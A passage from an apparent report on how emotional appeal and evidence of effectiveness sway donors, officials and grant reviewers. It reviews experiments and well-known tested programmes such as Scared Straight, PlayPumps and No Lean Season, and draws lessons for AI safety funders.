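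To infer donors' motives from gift size, Karlan and Wood have to assume that pure altruists give more than pure warm-glow donors. If altruists gave less, the model would imply that large donors give for warm glow, which would make the results hard to explain. They also have to assume that the altruist's satisfaction doesn't level off too quickly as the good done increases. If satisfaction grew with the logarithm of the good done, the altruist in the example would still give $100. If it levelled off faster, the altruist would give less, because a smaller gift to a more effective charity would do enough good. The model is one plausible explanation of the responses to the letters, but the experiment didn't test it against the alternatives.

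Two experiments provide better evidence that warm glow exists. In one by Null (2011), which Karlan and Wood describe, members of service clubs divided $100 among three charities. Most people split the money, although someone who cared only about expected results would have given all of it to the best charity. In the other, by Crumpler and Grossman (2008), most participants gave to a charity even though each dollar they gave reduced the experimenters' own donation by a dollar, so the charity gained nothing.

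The mailings suggest that paying for a good evaluation will not raise more money from a charity's average donor, though it probably won't lose much either. A charity that depends on many small gifts therefore has little financial reason to find out whether its programme works, but one that depends on a few large donors may have more reason if large and small donors really do respond differently.

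### What donors believe about charities

Donors may also neglect effectiveness because they do not know how much it varies. In *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2020), members of the public estimated that the most effective charities helping the global poor were about 1.5 times as effective as the average one, while experts estimated about 100 times. Participants who were told about a large difference gave more to the most effective charity and less to an average one.

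The experts' figure may well be too high. In Todd's data on several fields, the best measurable interventions are 3 to 10 times as effective as the mean. But even the bottom of that range is twice the public's estimate, so the public's estimate is probably too low whichever figure is closer to the truth.

This may help explain why evidence had so little effect in the Freedom from Hunger letters. The letters told donors that one charity's programme worked. Donors who assume nearly all charities work about equally well would learn little from that and have no reason to give more. Caviola's participants learned that charities differ in effectiveness, which is a reason to choose between them. If this explanation is right, a comparison of charities is more useful to a donor than a favourable report on one project.

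Correcting donors' mistaken beliefs would solve only part of the problem. In a later review, *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (2021), Caviola, Schubert and Greene distinguished mistakes about effectiveness from preferences that stand in the way of effective giving. Many people give to a cause because they feel connected to it, and some would make the same choice even with perfect information.

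Donors also judge charities by poor substitutes for effectiveness. Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, repeated Baron and Szymanska's work on biases in giving and confirmed at least four of its five hypotheses. They also found that people preferred a charity whose overhead someone else had already paid for, a medium-sized effect of 0.6 standard deviations. But a charity with a given total budget achieves the same amount no matter who pays for its overhead.

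Ratings can strongly influence donors who know little else about a charity. Karlan and Wood cite Yoruk's study of Charity Navigator, a website that scored charities mostly on their finances and governance. An extra star raised donations by 19.5% for relatively unknown charities but had no effect for better-known ones. So donors do respond to information, including information that has little to do with impact.

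### Mayors and government staff

Officials resemble professional grantmakers more than campus volunteers do, because they spend other people's money and have to justify their choices. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In the first, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they learned them. They placed more value on studies with larger samples. In the second, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the policy.

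The experiment is strong evidence that research findings can change what governments do, but it tested something close to the easiest possible case. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in revenue, and a mayor who adopts them can see fairly soon whether more people pay. The mayors also weren't choosing between the research and an inspiring rival proposal, so the experiment measured the influence of evidence but didn't compare it with the influence of appeal.

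Toma and Bell (2024), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, found that officials can struggle to use evidence even when they have it. They asked staff at several US government agencies to value programmes with different impacts. If a programme helps ten times as many people in the same way, its value should be about ten times as high. The officials' valuations had an elasticity of only 0.33, meaning they valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as highly. The general public was even less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

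Two simple aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, to 0.53. One showed two programmes side by side, and the other converted a programme's total cost into an annual cost per person affected. At that elasticity, a programme with ten times the impact would seem about 3.4 times as valuable, which is an improvement but still far less than ten times.

Some of this insensitivity could be reasonable, since a funder who doubts a claim should discount it, as the noisy-signal model implies. But scepticism doesn't easily explain why a change in presentation made such a difference, because neither aid gave the officials any reason to trust the figures more. It seems more likely that they found large numbers hard to evaluate one at a time.

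Better measurement alone may therefore not fix funding decisions. If a tenfold difference in impact only doubles a funder's enthusiasm, a good film can make up the difference much more easily. How a funder lays out the evidence may matter nearly as much as having it.

### Promotional words in grant proposals

Grant records have an advantage over most experiments on donors because the reviewers are experts and the grants are large, but nobody assigned the wording at random.

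Most of this research uses a list of 139 adjectives from Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*. The adjectives are examples of *promotional language*, words such as "unique" or "revolutionary" that praise a proposal where a neutral word would do. Millar and colleagues searched for them in 901,717 abstracts of projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The share of abstracts containing at least one of the adjectives rose from 72% in 1985 to 97% in 2020. Millar and colleagues had no data on rejected applications, so they could not tell whether the words helped applicants win funding.

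*Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers both funded and rejected grant applications. Its largest sample is 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a very large private funder in Denmark, which funded 16.8% of them. It also includes 2,649 proposals to the NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), all from one leading American university.

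The median proposal had about one promotional word in every hundred. At Novo Nordisk, each additional promotional word per hundred was associated with 46% higher odds of funding, after adjustment for the applicant's publications, citations, past grants, age and gender, and features of the proposal. The predicted chance of funding rose from about 11% for proposals with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most. The pattern was similar but less certain in the American proposals.

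In *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (2024), Qiu and colleagues reported much the same for 11,535 biomedical proposals, with odds ratios of 1.47 at Novo Nordisk and 1.51 at the NIH. The two papers' results are only partly independent, because both use Novo Nordisk proposals from the same years. Qiu and colleagues also found that younger applicants used more promotional words than the oldest ones (1.2% of words against 0.8%), and that those requesting the most money used more than those requesting the least (1.1% against 0.9%).

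#### Do the words fool reviewers or inform them?

Peng and colleagues also found that proposals with more promotional wording tended to be more novel, as measured by how unusual their combinations of references were. Among funded projects, those with more of this wording tended to go on to publish in more prestigious journals. The predicted average impact factor, a measure of how often other researchers cite a journal's papers, was 6.9 for projects with one promotional word per hundred and 8.6 for those with two. If the wording had mainly helped weak proposals get funded, the funded projects that used it most should have done worse than the others. Perhaps scientists with better ideas describe them more enthusiastically, and reviewers respond to the ideas rather than the salesmanship.

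This may not settle the matter. Novelty did not predict funding at Novo Nordisk, so the link between the words and novelty can't explain why reviewers there favoured proposals that used them. The impact factor measures citations to the journal as a whole, not to the paper itself. Journal editors may also like confident writing as much as grant reviewers do, so the same style could win both the grant and the publication without any difference in the science.

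The word list is also less precise than the label "promotional" suggests. It includes "important", "significant", "accurate" and "international". Millar and colleagues included an adjective if more than 30% of its uses were promotional, so many individual uses may be neutral. The NIH asks reviewers to score "significance" and "innovation", so an applicant who carefully addresses those criteria will use words from the list. This may explain some of the association.

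Peng and colleagues looked for a cause by replacing promotional words with neutral synonyms and having a language model rate the tone. Replacing every promotional word made the tone less positive in 88% of NSF proposals and 92% of NIH ones. No human reviewer read the altered versions, so this shows only that promotional words make a proposal sound more positive to the model. Some replacements, such as "different" for "revolutionary", also changed the claim. When they used both tone and promotional words to predict funding, tone had no significant association with it, which weakens the case that the words work by creating a positive impression.

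### Broad claims at the Gates Foundation

*Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) analysed 6,794 proposals that American life scientists submitted to the Gates Foundation between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals, but they still gave women's proposals lower scores. The difference remained after adjustment for topic and the applicant's publication record, but was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for word choice.

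Female applicants used more "narrow" words, which are specific to a topic, while male applicants used more "broad" words, which appear across many topics. Reviewers preferred the broad words. But Kolev and colleagues found that broad wording had a "neutral-to-negative" relationship with applicants' later publications and grants, and they suggest that reviewers may be "overly credulous" towards broad descriptions.

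This is better evidence of bad choices than anything in the Novo Nordisk data, because Kolev and colleagues followed both successful and unsuccessful applicants, while Peng and colleagues could follow only funded projects. The two findings are compatible, since broad words aren't necessarily promotional. But funders can't assume that what makes a proposal persuasive also predicts good work.

The Gates result may depend on how the foundation reviews proposals. ZME Science reported that a study of NIH review had not found the same pattern. It noted that the Gates Foundation uses reviewers from several disciplines, and that one reviewer's high rating can greatly improve a proposal's chances. A reviewer from another field may find a broad promise easier to appreciate than a narrow technical plan, and that reviewer's rating could help the proposal even if the others disagree.

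### Proposals written with chatbots

Most of these proposals predate ChatGPT. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* describes a 2026 study, led by Dashun Wang and Yifan Qian, of what has changed since. At the NIH, proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding. They were also less distinctive, resembling projects the agency had recently funded. Once funded, they led to more papers but not to a greater number of highly cited ones. At the NSF, such proposals were also less distinctive, but AI use had no significant relationship with either funding or the number of papers.

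Wang and Qian could not say why the NIH favoured these proposals. Qian suggested that human reviewers may reward safe projects that are likely to produce several papers, and that chatbots help applicants fit that template. Researchers who took up chatbots early may also differ from others in ways the records don't show.

Chatbots could also make polished writing less informative. If enthusiastic prose used to come more naturally to people with better ideas, reviewers could learn a little from it, but now anyone can produce it in seconds. In Frankel and Kartik's model, a signal loses value when weak applicants can send it as easily as strong ones, so the associations in the Novo Nordisk proposals of 2015 to 2022 may already be out of date.

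### Do these results apply to AI safety grantmakers?

The employees of AI companies who are starting to give resemble Freedom from Hunger's donors in that they choose for themselves where their own money goes. If evidence does appeal more to larger donors, that is encouraging. But "large" in that experiment meant $100, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for gifts of $1 million. Someone giving that much will probably spend longer deciding than people spend on a fundraising letter, and may hire an adviser.

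These experiments apply less directly to full-time grantmakers, who read many proposals and can question applicants. They also give away money that isn't theirs, so warm glow may matter less to them. Expertise probably makes people somewhat more sensitive to impact. Officials were more sensitive to it than the public in Toma and Bell's experiments, but their sensitivity was still low. The NIH's expert reviewers also funded a larger share of proposals with promotional wording, though the wording may not have been the reason. AI safety specialists are probably susceptible too.

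The size of any wording effect is very uncertain. If the whole association at Novo Nordisk were causal and held for AI safety, an applicant with a 20% chance of funding who went from one promotional word per hundred to two would raise that chance to about 27%. The true effect of the words alone is probably smaller. But counting promotional words misses most of what makes an AI safety pitch inspiring, such as the founder's story or the scale of the danger, since an applicant can describe even human extinction in neutral words.

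Toma and Bell's decision aids are easier to adopt, even though an AI safety funder rarely has an impact figure to start from. The funder could use proxies instead,
showing the campaign's cost per additional person who contacts a lawmaker and the course's cost per additional person who enters the field on the same page.

A funder could also test its own staff. It might take 200 applications, have someone rewrite each summary in neutral language, and randomly assign the original to one reviewer and the rewritten version to another. If the difference between two reviewers' scores has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, the test would have a good chance of detecting an average shift of 0.4 points. To learn whether any shift led to worse grants, the funder would have to follow the projects for years, including some it had turned down.

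## Inspiring programmes that were tested

Appeal sways some donors and reviewers, but this would do little harm if the most appealing programmes were usually the ones that worked. Eight well-known programmes outside AI safety give some idea of whether they are. They were chosen to include a mix of results, so the number of successes among them doesn't show how often appealing programmes work.

| Programme | What attracted support | Strongest test | Result |
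|---|---|---|---|
| Scared Straight | A film of prisoners confronting teenagers | Nine controlled trials | More reoffending |
| D.A.R.E. | Police officers teaching children to refuse drugs | Pooled controlled evaluations | Little or no effect on drug use |
| PlayPumps | Children pumping water as they played | Field evaluation | Poor substitute for hand pumps in many villages |
| Microcredit | Stories of poor women starting businesses | Six randomised trials | More business activity, no average fall in poverty |
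| "truth" | Defiant advertisements against tobacco companies | Comparison of areas with more and less advertising | Less teenage smoking |
| MTV Shuga | A television drama about young people and HIV | Randomised trial at 80 sites | More HIV testing, no more condom use |
| Insecticide-treated bednets | Mostly trial results | Randomised trials that counted child deaths | Fewer deaths |
| No Lean Season | Mostly trial results | Randomised trial of the expanded programme | Much smaller effect than in the pilots |

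### Success stories without a comparison group

In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began a programme to frighten teenagers away from crime. The teenagers visited the prison, where inmates confronted them with often exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television film about the programme, *Scared Straight*, reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months afterwards. More than 30 American jurisdictions soon copied the programme.

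The idea had strong political appeal. According to *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013), it suited people who wanted to get tough on crime, and it gave prisoners a way to do some good. It was also very cheap. One estimate put the cost of a similar programme in Maryland at less than $1 per participant.

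The film had no comparison group. James Finckenauer used one in a trial of the New Jersey programme, published in 1982, which assigned 82 young people either to visit the prison or not. Over the next six months, 41% of those who visited committed new offences, compared with 11% of those who did not.

That 11% also explains the film's figure. If the offences in the comparison group were spread evenly over the six months, about 94% of that group would have been law-abiding after three months without visiting the prison. The exact match is partly luck, since the two groups were made up of different teenagers. But the film probably credited the programme with good behaviour that would have happened anyway, as a funder would by crediting the course in the earlier example with all 60 of its graduates' jobs.

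Finckenauer's trial had a serious flaw, because three of the eleven referring agencies assigned teenagers incorrectly. But Petrosino and colleagues found eight other trials, and none gave good evidence that prison visits reduce crime. The nine trials involved 946 young people in eight states between 1967 and 1992. Seven reported how many reoffended, and their combined odds ratio for reoffending was 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). In a group where 30% would otherwise reoffend, that would raise the figure to about 42% (range 33% to 53%). Leaving out Finckenauer's New Jersey trial reduces the odds ratio to 1.47, which is still statistically significant.

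Only two of the seven trials found a statistically significant increase on their own. An official who ran a single local trial would probably have got an unclear result. It took several trials, most of them small, to establish that the visits were likely to do harm.

Almost any cheaper form of evaluation would have favoured the programme. In Illinois, the participants, parents and teachers surveyed all supported it, but police contact was slightly more common among the visitors (17% against 12%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). In California, visitors did better than the comparison group on all eight measures of attitude, but 81% of them were arrested within a year, against 67% of the comparison group. In Texas, the programme seemed to have helped when judged by teenagers' own reports, but to have done harm when judged by court records.

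Researchers still don't know why the visits did harm. One theory was that brutal presentations provoked the teenagers into defiance, but one of the worst results came from a Michigan reformatory tour that apparently included no presentation. Sixty boys were assigned either to take the tour or to do nothing, and 43% of those who toured reoffended, compared with 17% of the others. A funder can therefore have good evidence that a programme does harm without having a good explanation of why.

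### Support that outlasts bad results

When the California results came out, the authorities ended the evaluation and kept the programme. In Illinois, researchers concluded in 1979 that continuing or expanding prison tours would be "ill advised". In 2003 the state's governor signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to set up prison tours for children at risk of committing crimes.

Television helped maintain interest in prison visits as a way to prevent crime. A follow-up film in 1999 reported that 10 of 12 participants had avoided offending for three months, again with no comparison group. The original producer, Arnold Shapiro, later made a weekly series, *Beyond Scared Straight*, which revived interest in the visits and became the highest-rated programme in the A&E channel's history.

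Shapiro objected that the trials were old and that the programme had changed a lot since. That is fair for any particular new version, because nobody had published a randomised trial since 1992. But Petrosino and colleagues found no sign that results had improved over the years the trials covered, and they argued that anyone running a new version should have to show that it is different. Given the record, that seems right. Government agencies, though, have little reason to spend scarce research money on a programme that most experts already think is harmful, so its supporters can keep saying that nobody has tested the current version.

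D.A.R.E., or Drug Abuse Resistance Education, had even wider support. Police officers visited classrooms to teach children about drugs and how to refuse them. By the early 1990s it was the most widely used school drug-prevention programme in the United States. In 1994, researchers pooled eight of the more rigorous evaluations and found an average short-term effect on drug use of 0.06 standard deviations, with individual results from 0.00 to 0.11. Other researchers criticised that analysis because four of the eight evaluations were written for D.A.R.E. agencies. If those four were biased, they probably overstated the effect. Studies that followed pupils for more than a year have not shown lasting effects on drug use.

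D.A.R.E. eventually responded, first with a redesigned curriculum. Sloboda and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial of more than 17,000 students and reported in 2009 that students who took it were somewhat more likely to drink and smoke than those who did not. D.A.R.E. then adopted a different curriculum, *keepin' it REAL*, which other researchers had already developed and tested in Arizona schools with some success. Choosing a programme that had already been tested was an improvement, but the Arizona trials did not test the curriculum as taught by police officers across the country.

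These supporters could have been sensible and sincere. A police officer who teaches a friendly class every week sees children who enjoy the lessons, and most of those children will never have a serious drug problem. The officer cannot tell from the classroom that the lessons have no effect on average. Finckenauer described a more general pattern, the "panacea phenomenon", in which officials and journalists seize on quick, cheap cures for difficult social problems.

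### Visible activity

Donors can also mistake activity for results. The PlayPump was a merry-go-round connected to a pump, so that children would raise water for their village as they played. BYU Design Review's *The PlayPump* describes how the image of smiling African children spinning as water gushed from a well inspired millions of dollars in donations. The charity behind it installed over 1,500 pumps and promised 4,000 more, which it said would help bring clean water to over 10 million people.

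The pump's backers were experienced organisations. It won a World Bank award in 2000. In September 2006 Laura Bush, then First Lady, announced that two US government agencies and two foundations would invest $16.4 million over three years, according to UNICEF. Stanford Biodesign lists UNICEF among the organisations that agreed in 2005 to bring the pumps to Mozambique. In 2007 UNICEF published an evaluation that was apparently the first negative review of the pumps.

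Nobody ran a randomised trial of the PlayPump, but some of its problems were clear without one. Turning the wheel took more force than an ordinary merry-go-round, so children tired quickly and lost interest. The World's *The Promise and Perils of Playpump* (2013) reported that the pumps cost almost four times as much as a traditional hand pump and were hard to maintain. It described villagers who had lost their drinking water and had to walk 40 minutes to a neighbouring village, whose residents resented sharing their water with 150 more families. It also noted that PlayPumps could work well in some places as a secondary source of water.

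A donor could have used arithmetic to find the largest problem. Ten million people divided among 5,500 pumps is about 1,800 people per pump. They would need about 27,000 litres a day at 15 litres each, a common minimum standard in emergencies. The maker advertised about 1,400 litres an hour, so children would have had to play for more than 19 hours a day. A funder can make this kind of check for free, even on a project that no trial could test.

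The Case Foundation, one of the main donors, later acknowledged that the programme had failed, and PlayPumps International closed. The South African company that designed the pump continued with other funding and was still installing the pumps in 2022.

Microcredit lenders gave small loans to poor people, mostly women, to start or expand businesses. The stories of borrowers who escaped poverty were often true, and lenders could point to very high repayment rates. Muhammad Yunus and the Grameen Bank, which he founded in Bangladesh, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. But a high repayment rate shows only that borrowers paid the money back, which they might have done from business profits, wages or another loan.

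Banerjee, Karlan and Zinman summarised the first good evidence in *Six Randomized Evaluations of Microcredit* (2015), which covered Bosnia, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Mongolia and Morocco. According to IPA's *Evidence on Microcredit*, access to loans expanded business activity but did not, on average, reduce poverty or empower women. The loans were also not harmful on average, contrary to critics who had accused lenders of trapping the poor in debt.

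These averages could hide benefits for some borrowers. Most of the trials compared places where a lender offered loans with places where it did not, and many people who could borrow chose not to. If one person in five takes a loan, a gain of $100 for each borrower appears as an average gain of $20. Even so, none of the six trials found effects close to the original claim that microcredit would transform the lives of the poor.

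The response to the microcredit trials was more encouraging than the response to the Scared Straight trials. IPA, a research organisation that helped lead the microcredit trials, reports that the American aid agency USAID and some microfinance institutions used the evidence to move from traditional microcredit towards other approaches. The findings may have been easier to accept because lenders could respond to modest benefits by redesigning their loans. People who ran prison visits had to admit that they had hurt children by making them more likely to commit crimes.

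### Emotional appeals that changed behaviour

None of this shows that emotional appeals fail. The American "truth" campaign, which began in 2000, used money from a legal settlement between tobacco companies and the states. Its advertisements invited teenagers to be angry with the industry instead of lecturing them about their health. In one of the best known, young people piled body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters.

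The "truth" antismoking campaign reached some parts of the country much more heavily than others, so researchers could compare them. In *Evidence of a Dose-Response Relationship Between "truth" Antismoking Ads and Youth Smoking Prevalence* (2005), Farrelly and colleagues found that teenage smoking fell faster where there was more advertising. Nationally, the share of students who smoked fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. They attributed about 22% of that decline, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign, which amounts to several hundred thousand fewer teenage smokers.

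This is good evidence but weaker than a randomised trial. Exposure to the advertisements was not randomised across areas, and cigarette prices and other anti-smoking policies were changing at the same time. Farrelly and colleagues adjusted for several such differences but could have missed others. Most of the decline also had other causes, so crediting the campaign with the whole drop would have overstated its effect by a factor of between four and five.

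The evidence for MTV Shuga, a television drama that includes information about HIV in stories about young people's love lives, is stronger. Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera (2019), in *The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, tested its third season in south-west Nigeria. They randomly assigned 54 of 80 screening sites to show Shuga and the other 26 to show a drama unrelated to HIV. They interviewed 4,986 young adults before the screenings and again at least eight months later.

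The most convincing result concerns HIV testing, because it did not rely on self-reports. Everyone who attended a health camp after the follow-up interview received a voucher for a free test, and the researchers recorded who used it. Shuga raised the share who used it by 3.1 percentage points, from about 3% to about 6%. Viewers also knew more about how HIV spreads and is treated, and had less hostile attitudes towards people with HIV.

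Results for sexual behaviour were more mixed. Shuga had no detectable effect on condom use, whether researchers asked participants about it or offered them a choice between condoms and cash. The share of people with more than one current partner fell by about 3 percentage points. Among women, the chance of testing positive for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, fell by 55%. However, the infection was rare in the sample and the effect among men was not statistically significant, so the testing result deserves more confidence than the chlamydia result. The World Bank's estimate that each dollar spent on Shuga could bring up to $150 in health benefits relies on the chlamydia result.

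Banerjee and colleagues also asked viewers how absorbed they had been in the story. The effects on knowledge and some other outcomes were larger among the more absorbed viewers. This fits the theory that emotional involvement makes people more receptive, but absorption was not randomly assigned, and those viewers may already have been readier to change. Neither telling viewers about other viewers' attitudes nor giving them tickets for friends made a difference. Friends who had not seen the show may have learned a few facts about HIV from those who had, but their attitudes and behaviour did not improve.

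That last result matters for campaigns that expect a message to spread, because if a film about AI risk works as Shuga did, it will mainly affect the people who watch it. Viewers are also more likely to take an easy single step, such as using a voucher, than to change a habit. The AI campaign from the earlier example could adapt the voucher idea by giving viewers of its film and viewers of an unrelated film numbered cards to send to a lawmaker, then counting how many arrive from each group.

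The producers used the trial to improve the series and to raise money. J-PAL's *Improving youth sexual health through educational entertainment* says that writers of later seasons moved the educational messages from subplots into the main story because viewers had not acted on brief mentions of condoms. One subplot had backfired with some viewers, who became more sympathetic to a rich, attractive character who abused a partner. In 2021 the Global Innovation Fund, which cited the trial, gave $675,000 for new seasons. The series and its spin-offs have since aired in 72 countries, and KBC's *Season 2 of MTV Shuga Mashariki greenlit for 2026* announced another season of the Kenyan version.

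The show may not have the same effect in every country it reaches. The trial's participants watched the whole season in two sittings at a community centre or school, and someone half-watching an episode at home may take in much less.

### Good trials and larger programmes

Charities have run lively campaigns to pay for insecticide-treated bednets, but the case for the nets rests mostly on how far they reduce deaths. Christian Lengeler's *Insecticide-treated bed nets and curtains for preventing malaria* (2004) pooled the randomised trials and found that nets reduced deaths among young children by 17% compared with no nets. This would save about 5.5 lives a year for every 1,000 children protected. Few charitable programmes have trials that measured their actual goal rather than a proxy.

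Nets also seem to have worked when governments and charities handed out hundreds of millions of them. Bhatt and colleagues, in *The effect of malaria control on Plasmodium falciparum in Africa between 2000 and 2015* (2015), estimated that malaria control prevented 663 million cases over that period and that nets accounted for 68% of them. The estimate comes from a model rather than a trial, but the mechanism is simple enough to make it credible, since a net works for anyone who sleeps under it, regardless of who delivered it or why.

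Despite good evidence for the nets, GiveWell took the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for them, off its list of top charities in 2013 because it doubted that the foundation could use more money effectively in the near term. It put the foundation back a year later.

No Lean Season also began with strong trials. In rural Bangladesh, farm labourers' families often go hungry between planting and harvest, when there is little work. Researchers offered households a small grant or loan on condition that someone travelled elsewhere to find a job. According to VoxDev's *The path to scale*, the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58% in the first trial, in 2008. The households that received it spent 30–35% more and ate an extra 550–700 calories per person a day, about a full meal. One and three years later, they were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely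 to send someone.

The charity Evidence Action turned the idea into a programme that offered loans of roughly $20. The foundation Good Ventures gave nearly $3 million to develop it. In November 2017 GiveWell named it a top charity, estimating that it was about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then two trials had succeeded, but in a third, in 2013, the offer apparently failed to increase migration, perhaps because of political violence that year.

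Evidence Action was already testing the programme again as it grew, which few charities do. In 2017 it offered loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before, and loosened the rules so that 77% of households were eligible instead of 49%. The researchers' preliminary analysis found no evidence that the programme had changed migration, income or food consumption. GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season’s top charity status* gives three possible explanations:

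- Staff may have lent mainly to people who were going to migrate anyway.
- Severe floods may have made 2017 an unusually bad year.
- The programme may simply not work at that scale, for instance because conditions had changed or because the pilots had used unusually receptive villages.

The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that the programme lent to the wrong people. Staff had targets for the number of loans, and people who already planned to travel were the easiest to sign up. If so, the programme made the same mistake as the Scared Straight film. Its staff would have seen borrowers leave for the city and come back with money, but much of that would have happened without a loan.

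GiveWell had expected the programme to achieve 80% of the increase in migration measured in the most successful part of the 2014 trial. It lowered this figure to 40%, which halved its estimate of cost-effectiveness, and removed the programme from its list with Evidence Action's agreement. A later and less bleak analysis, *Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023, preliminary draft), put the effect of the loan offer at 12 percentage points at scale, against 25 to 40 in the pilots. That is between 30% and 48% of the original effect, so GiveWell's rough guess of 40% looks reasonable. Effects on neighbours and the move into new regions could explain at most a third of the drop. The paper attributes most of it to the way organisations delegate work to field staff, a more formal version of the same explanation.

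The disappointing trial was only part of the reason the programme closed. In early 2019, according to GiveWell's *Evidence Action is shutting down No Lean Season*, Evidence Action staff reported that the local partner had told them of improperly granted government licences and an official's request for a bribe. Evidence Action ended the partnership, and the partner largely refused to cooperate with an investigation. Separately, an accident at a brick kiln killed five people from households that had received the programme's money. The Global Innovation Fund suspended its funding, according to its *No Lean Season*. Given the 2017 results, Evidence Action decided that finding a new partner was not worthwhile. GiveWell agreed, but said it did not consider the programme "bad" or "ineffective", only unlikely to be among the best uses of money.

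This is how an evidence-based charity should behave, but it still shows the limits of asking for demonstrated efficacy. A funder who relied on the trials in 2017 made a reasonable choice and was wrong by a factor of two or more. Eva Vivalt's *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?* (2020) found more generally that larger development programmes tended to have smaller effects. A funder considering expanding a successful course for AI safety researchers from 100 places to 1,000 should expect a similar decline.

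### How often promising programmes fail

People retell the stories of Scared Straight and PlayPumps because an inspiring idea that hurts the people it was meant to help is more memorable than a dull programme with no effect. Thousands of dull programmes may have failed without anyone writing about them. The famous failures therefore show that an inspiring programme can do harm, but not how often this happens or whether inspiring programmes fail more often than others.

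Larger and less selective collections of trials give a better idea of how often programmes fail. Banerjee and colleagues cite a systematic review by Padian and colleagues, which found that only one in seven programmes to prevent the sexual transmission of HIV was effective. American education has a similar record. In *Randomized Controlled Trials Commissioned by the Institute of Education Sciences Since 2002* (2013), the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy counted 90 programmes and judged that 11 (12%) had positive effects and the rest had weak effects or none. Most of these programmes must have looked promising to someone, since a government agency or a research funder paid to test them.

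Evidence Action's own history shows what such failures look like from close up. Evidence Action's *Exited programs* describes three others besides No Lean Season:

- No Sugar warned schoolgirls in Botswana about the risk of HIV from older men. A 2005 study had found that similar information made girls 28% less likely to become pregnant, but the new trial showed no clear benefit.
- A programme of nutrition advice for mothers in Kenya copied a successful one in Malawi. Its evaluation was inconclusive because of contamination, which usually means that the comparison group was exposed to the programme too.
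- A scheme that sent young volunteers to tutor Kenyan schoolchildren ended for lack of money. The volunteers reported that 65% of the children moved up at least one reading level, but the page mentions no comparison group.

Two of these three programmes started from a positive study elsewhere, and neither reproduced the result. Evidence Action gave up all three, so they can't be used to estimate its overall success rate, but they suggest that one good trial in another country is only modest support for a programme.

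#### Are the failure rates too pessimistic?

A trial that finds no statistically significant effect has not shown that the effect is zero. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs Are Often Uninformative*, examined 141 large education trials in Britain and the United States. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and the average confidence interval was 0.30 wide. At that width, a trial of a programme whose true effect was 0.06 would show a significant benefit only about one time in eight. Some of the programmes listed as "no effect" therefore probably had small benefits that the trials could not detect.

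This doesn't mean that most of the programmes were worth funding. An effect too small for a large trial to detect may still be valuable if a programme is very cheap, but it is rarely what the applicant promised. In these fields, roughly one programme in seven or eight clearly works, a fair number may help a little, and a few do harm.

These rates may not carry over to AI safety. AI safety programmes often cannot learn from earlier attempts with measurable outcomes, as HIV and education programmes can, so their success rate might be lower. But the field is young, and its best opportunities may still be open.

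#### What a rate of one in seven implies for a funder

The share of programmes that work is most useful as a starting point for judging a particular one. Suppose that share is one in seven, and a funder hears glowing testimonials from a programme's participants. Perhaps 95% of effective programmes could produce such testimonials, but so could 85% of ineffective ones, judging by how much people liked prison visits and D.A.R.E. The testimonials should then raise the funder's estimate of the chance that the programme works from about 14% to about 16%. If the programme has instead succeeded in a trial that detects a real effect 80% of the time and wrongly shows a benefit 2.5% of the time, the estimate should rise to about 84%. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap would remain large under most plausible ones.

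None of these collections of trials recorded how inspiring the programmes were, so they can't show whether more inspiring programmes fail more often. To find out, someone could ask people who don't know the results to rate how inspiring the original proposals for tested programmes were. If 7% of the more inspiring half worked and 17% of the less inspiring half did, a study would need about 330 programmes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone does this, a funder has no good reason to treat an inspiring pitch as a warning sign, though it is poor evidence that the programme works.

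## What social-movement research says about rhetoric and results

Researchers could test MTV Shuga by showing it at some sites and not others, but a movement that wants a national law has only one legislature to persuade. Sociologists and political scientists therefore mostly compare organisations, places or years and try to rule out other explanations. They study three outcomes that are easy to confuse: attention (people see a message or the press reports it), recruitment (people join, donate or turn up) and policy change (a government or company does something different). The Chinese democracy movement of 1989 won worldwide attention and mobilised huge numbers of citizens within weeks, but the army crushed it before it won democratic reforms.

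### The three framing tasks

In sociology, a frame is a simplified account of events that a movement uses to win supporters and weaken opponents. Benford and Snow (2000), in *Framing Processes and Social Movements*, reviewed the research on frames and divided a movement's work into three tasks:

- *Diagnostic framing* identifies a problem and who or what is to blame for it.
- *Prognostic framing* proposes a solution and a plan for reaching it.
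- *Motivational framing* gives people a reason to act.

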